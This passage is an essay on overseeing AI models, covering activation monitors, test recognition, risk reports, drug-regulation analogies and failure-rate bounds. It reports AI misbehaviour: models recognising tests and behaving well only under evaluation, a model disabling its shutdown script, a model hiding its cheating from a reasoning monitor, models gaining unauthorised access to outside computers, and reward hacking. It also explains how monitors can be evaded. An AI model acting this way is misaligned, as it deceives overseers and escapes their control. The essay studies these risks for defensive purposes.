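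Monitors that read activations might help oversee models without a full explanation of how they work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and describes probes that detect it in real time. Because Goodfire has a commercial interest, independent tests of these probes would be useful.

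The other priority is to find the causes of incidents. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers in four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. An investigator would want to know whether a model represented its targets as real when it attacked them, and its actions alone may not show this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known by August to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

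### The case for keeping the ambitious goal

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set a higher target in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares the aim to a medical scan that would reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, among many other things, before a model's release. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei strongly expected a reliable scan within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so this was perhaps 3% of the total.

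Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of fully understanding models a few days after DeepMind's announcement. Gao compared studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave the programmer mistaken for a long time. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argued that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will still work on a very different future model. Barkai and Leibler's equation gave biologists that kind of knowledge about chemotaxis.

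A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have named the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, so a field whose researchers must name such benefits first will miss its most important discoveries. DeepMind's researchers accept that undirected work sometimes produces the largest advances. They think interpretability researchers already do more of it than its results justify because those researchers enjoy it, and they recommend pausing after about two weeks to check whether an exploration has produced anything useful.

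The ambitious goal looks somewhat more feasible now than it did in December 2025, because the recent work on neurons found many more readable parts than most researchers expected. Cammarata describes his retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. But that network classifies images, and nobody makes a similar claim about a leading language model. The two programmes can also coexist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists them as two of six research orientations. People who oversee a deployed model have to work with the partial evidence available today.

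### A model that recognised its tests

Partial evidence changed the conclusion of one audit. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. This could have meant that Anthropic had solved the problem, or that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well because it recognised them.

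To find a direction that represented being tested, Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a conversation with a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations to weaken its recognition of tests, and reran the alignment tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%.

The 8% figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests present temptations and the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The subtraction could also have damaged the model in some other way, so the result means little unless subtracting random vectors of the same length has a smaller effect. Even so, the result was enough to show that the original 0% was not good evidence of alignment. Nanda emphasises how simple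 the method was. It did not require a circuit or a full list of features, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Using a different tool, Anthropic found the same problem in a later model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Translations of the model's activations into text indicated that it had recognised some tests without mentioning it. An auditor who searched the written reasoning for words like "test" would have missed these cases. Such translations can contain invented details, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods.

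Looking inside a model can also show that a safety measure doesn't do what it appears to do. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and check the result by asking it questions. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on the questions would therefore be poor evidence that an attacker couldn't recover the knowledge.

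Sometimes reading a model's written reasoning and changing its prompt is enough to explain a worrying behaviour. DeepMind's researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

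### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Developers have begun to combine such evidence into written arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. The report calls severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on its absence.

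Anthropic supports this central claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If models behave well because they recognise tests, the experience with earlier models and the tests of the new ones could both be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

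METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

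METR's review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm can be sound even if nobody knows the model's intentions. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff already make heavy use of a more capable, unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the cybersecurity incidents.

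### How medicine manages without mechanisms

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators require trials rather than a complete account of a drug's mechanism. The trials start with small groups to find a tolerable dose, then usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Approval covers particular conditions and doses. Manufacturers and regulators keep collecting reports of harm afterwards, because a trial is too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case.

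The painkiller rofecoxib shows why surveillance after approval matters. American regulators approved it in 1999, and tens of millions of people had used it by the time its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. A long trial had found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking a placebo.

Partial knowledge of a mechanism can also be very useful. Researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, but they know how an overdose destroys the liver. The body turns part of the drug into a poison. Glutathione normally neutralises this poison, but a large dose uses up the glutathione. Knowing this lets doctors save patients with acetylcysteine, which helps the liver make more glutathione, even without a settled explanation of how the drug relieves pain.

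Overseers of AI models can copy much of drug regulation. Tests before release correspond to trials, limits on a model's tools and permissions to doses, and searches of its records to surveillance. Searching records thoroughly can be hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2%, more closely and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

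### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Patients know they are in a trial, which is why researchers give some of them placebos, but a patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way inside and outside the clinic. Testers can reduce the difference in a model's behavior by building tests from real requests, much as doctors make a placebo look like the drug. This is harder when the test involves an opportunity to do serious harm, because testers can't offer a real one.

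Infections and tumours are a closer parallel than side effects, because they change in response to treatment. When doctors first treated tuberculosis with streptomycin alone in the 1940s, many patients improved and then relapsed with resistant bacteria. The drug had killed the susceptible bacteria and left the others to multiply. Chemotherapy can select for resistant cancer cells in the same way.

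Training a model against a monitor can have a similar effect. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor reading its written reasoning found plans to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about its plans.

Even using a monitor to choose between finished models can make it less useful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models misbehave, and a monitor catches 90 of them without raising any false alarms. Discarding those 90 leaves 910 models and cuts the share that misbehave from 10% to 1.1%, but the monitor can't detect any of the ten that remain. If the developers then report that their chosen model passed the monitor, they are counting the same evidence twice. They need a second monitor that they have not used for training or selection.

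Doctors combine drugs to delay resistance. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists drug A and, independently, the same proportion resists drug B. Among a billion bacteria, about ten resist each drug, but the chance that even one resists both is only about one in ten million. Two monitors can help in the same way. If each misses one bad action in 100 and their errors are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If both tend to miss the same actions, together they may still miss one in 100. A monitor that reads a model's text and another that reads its activations seem more likely to fail independently than two that read the same text, but developers would have to measure this.

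Deployed models differ from infecting bacteria in two ways that matter for oversight. Bacteria keep mutating in a patient, whereas a released model's parameters stay fixed until its developers train it again, so the developers decide when selection happens and which monitors to keep out of it. Unlike bacteria, a model may also have learned about monitoring methods from descriptions in its training data, and could use that information to evade a monitor it has never encountered.

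### What 10,000 clean trials establish

Suppose that a company wants to let an AI agent edit its code. Testers give the agent 10,000 tasks drawn at random from real use, and it never changes anything outside its assigned folder. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

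$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests can't rule out 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. That might be acceptable if each failure misplaces a file that someone can restore, but not if it deletes a customer database. To reduce the bound to 30 failures in 100 million uses, testers would need 10 million trials without a failure.

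Testers can often get a tighter bound on the failure rate by choosing which tasks to test. Suppose that 1% of tasks give the agent access to systems that customers depend on. A random sample of 10,000 tasks contains only about 100 of these, so even if none of these fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for this group is about 3%. In 100 million uses there would be a million such tasks, and up to 30,000 of them could go wrong. If the testers run another 10,000 trials on this group alone without a failure, that number falls to about 300.

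These calculations assume that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the original 10,000 trials provide as much evidence as 8,000 would with perfect detection, and the bound rises from 30,000 failures to 37,500. The calculations also assume that the tests resemble later use, but attackers can make later use different. Someone who finds a prompt that makes the agent misbehave can publish it, and thousands of people may then use it even though it never appeared in the tests.

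An agent's ability to recognise tests weakens the bound more. Suppose the agent recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 are informative, so the bound is 0.3%, or 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the agent recognises every trial, the clean record gives no bound on its behaviour outside tests.

### Evidence from screens, robustness tests and partial models

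A perturbation screen could help testers decide which tasks to try. Suppose ablating a few attention heads makes the agent leave its folder, and these heads respond mainly to written instructions about limits. The testers could then write tasks in which the limits are only implied, for example by the name of the folder. If the intact agent fails on these, the company can restrict it to tasks with explicit limits. The screen alone would not show that the intact agent fails, because ablation may cause mistakes that the intact network never makes.

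Robustness tests can set a limit on how long an agent works unsupervised, much like a dose. Testers might let the agent work alone for one hour, then two, four and eight, until it begins to break its limits. If the first failures appear at eight hours, the company might allow two. Testers could repeat the tests after compressing the model or fine-tuning it on the company's code. This safety margin assumes that behaviour gets worse gradually as conditions get harder, but some networks fail suddenly when they lose one more neuron. Testers should therefore look for sudden failures within the range they intend to allow.

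Partial models can help identify which trials to count. A probe that detects when the model recognizes a test could separate the 1,000 informative trials from the other 9,000, which would give a weaker but better justified bound. Another model could measure how far a new task is from the tasks in the trials and send unfamiliar ones to a person, as biologists can do when a predicted response is unlike any in their data. But the probe may fail on unfamiliar tasks, where the company most needs it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

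A monitor on the deployed agent also needs people, or other models, to check its warnings. Suppose the agent fails 30,000 times in 100 million uses, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless uses. It would catch 27,000 failures and raise about a million false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its warnings would be real. At two minutes per warning, people would need more than 34,000 hours to check them all. A second automated stage, like Anthropic's review of flagged transcripts, makes the work manageable but can discard real failures.

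### When to test again

Approval for an agent should lapse when the facts behind it change. A company could agree in advance to retest the agent or reduce its permissions if:

- developers change its parameters, including by fine-tuning;
- it gets new tools, works for longer without supervision, or begins to work with many other agents;
- more of its tasks fall outside the range of the trials;
- it recognises tests more often, or does more of its reasoning without writing it down;
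- developers start to use one of its monitors in training;
- someone confirms a serious failure.

Operators should reduce a model's permissions immediately after a serious failure, while investigators look for the cause. One failure in 10,000 trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.03% to about 0.047%, but the failure might be the first sign of a problem that affects a whole class of tasks, and the calculation can't show whether it is.

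The developer should not be the only one to judge whether a trigger has been reached, because it has a commercial reason to read ambiguous evidence as falling short. It helps if outsiders can see the data too. For example, Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that its models will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

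### Whether tests can ever certify a very capable model

Critics of this whole approach argue that it can't work for a model capable enough to deceive its overseers. A safe model passes the tests, and so does a dangerous one that recognises them. The logic follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}$$

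If both kinds of model are certain to pass, the last fraction is 1, and passing any number of tests gives no evidence about which kind a model is. The dangerous model could wait for an opportunity that no tester can imitate. Hendrycks and Hiscott warn that general descriptions leave out rare cases, which is especially relevant here because a deceptive model would choose the rare case in which it acts.

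One reply is that testers can make the tests harder for a dangerous model to pass. Suppose that suppressing its recognition of tests makes it fail 8% of them, the rate in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. It would then pass 100 tests in a row with probability $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%, so a clean record would reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of about 4,000. This assumes that the suppression works. A more capable model might recognise tests from many clues, and a vector based on a few prompts might remove only some of them. Testers would therefore need to verify the suppression, and nobody has shown that they can do so in a model that is trying to mislead them.

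Another reply is to rely less on the model's good behaviour. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed testing whether safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to defeat them. In their experiments, one team used GPT-4, as the untrusted model, to write programming solutions with hidden flaws. The other team tried to catch the flaws with a weaker but more trusted model and limited human checking. This approach, called AI control, doesn't require overseers to establish the model's goals. They grant the model a permission only if the safeguards withstand the best attacks the first team can devise. But people may fail to imagine the attacks a more capable model would find, and safeguards can fail through ordinary carelessness, as they did when a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet.

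Supporters of the ambitious programme argue that if tests stop being informative as models improve, and safeguards become easier to defeat, overseers will eventually need to know what a model is computing. They think researchers should start working on that long before overseers need it. This is a good reason to keep funding full reverse engineering, but it does not help anyone who has to decide about a model this year, and the project may fail if networks turn out to be irreducibly complex.

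Some of the disagreement is about what "certify" means. No finite number of trials can show that a very capable model is safe to trust with anything, and no drug has to meet that standard. An overseer can still defend a narrower decision, such as letting an agent edit code when a person reviews the changes and can reverse them, but the case is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo. If a single such action could cause a catastrophe, an upper bound of 30,000 failures in 100 million uses is far too high, and overseers who can't establish a much lower one should not allow the model to take those actions.
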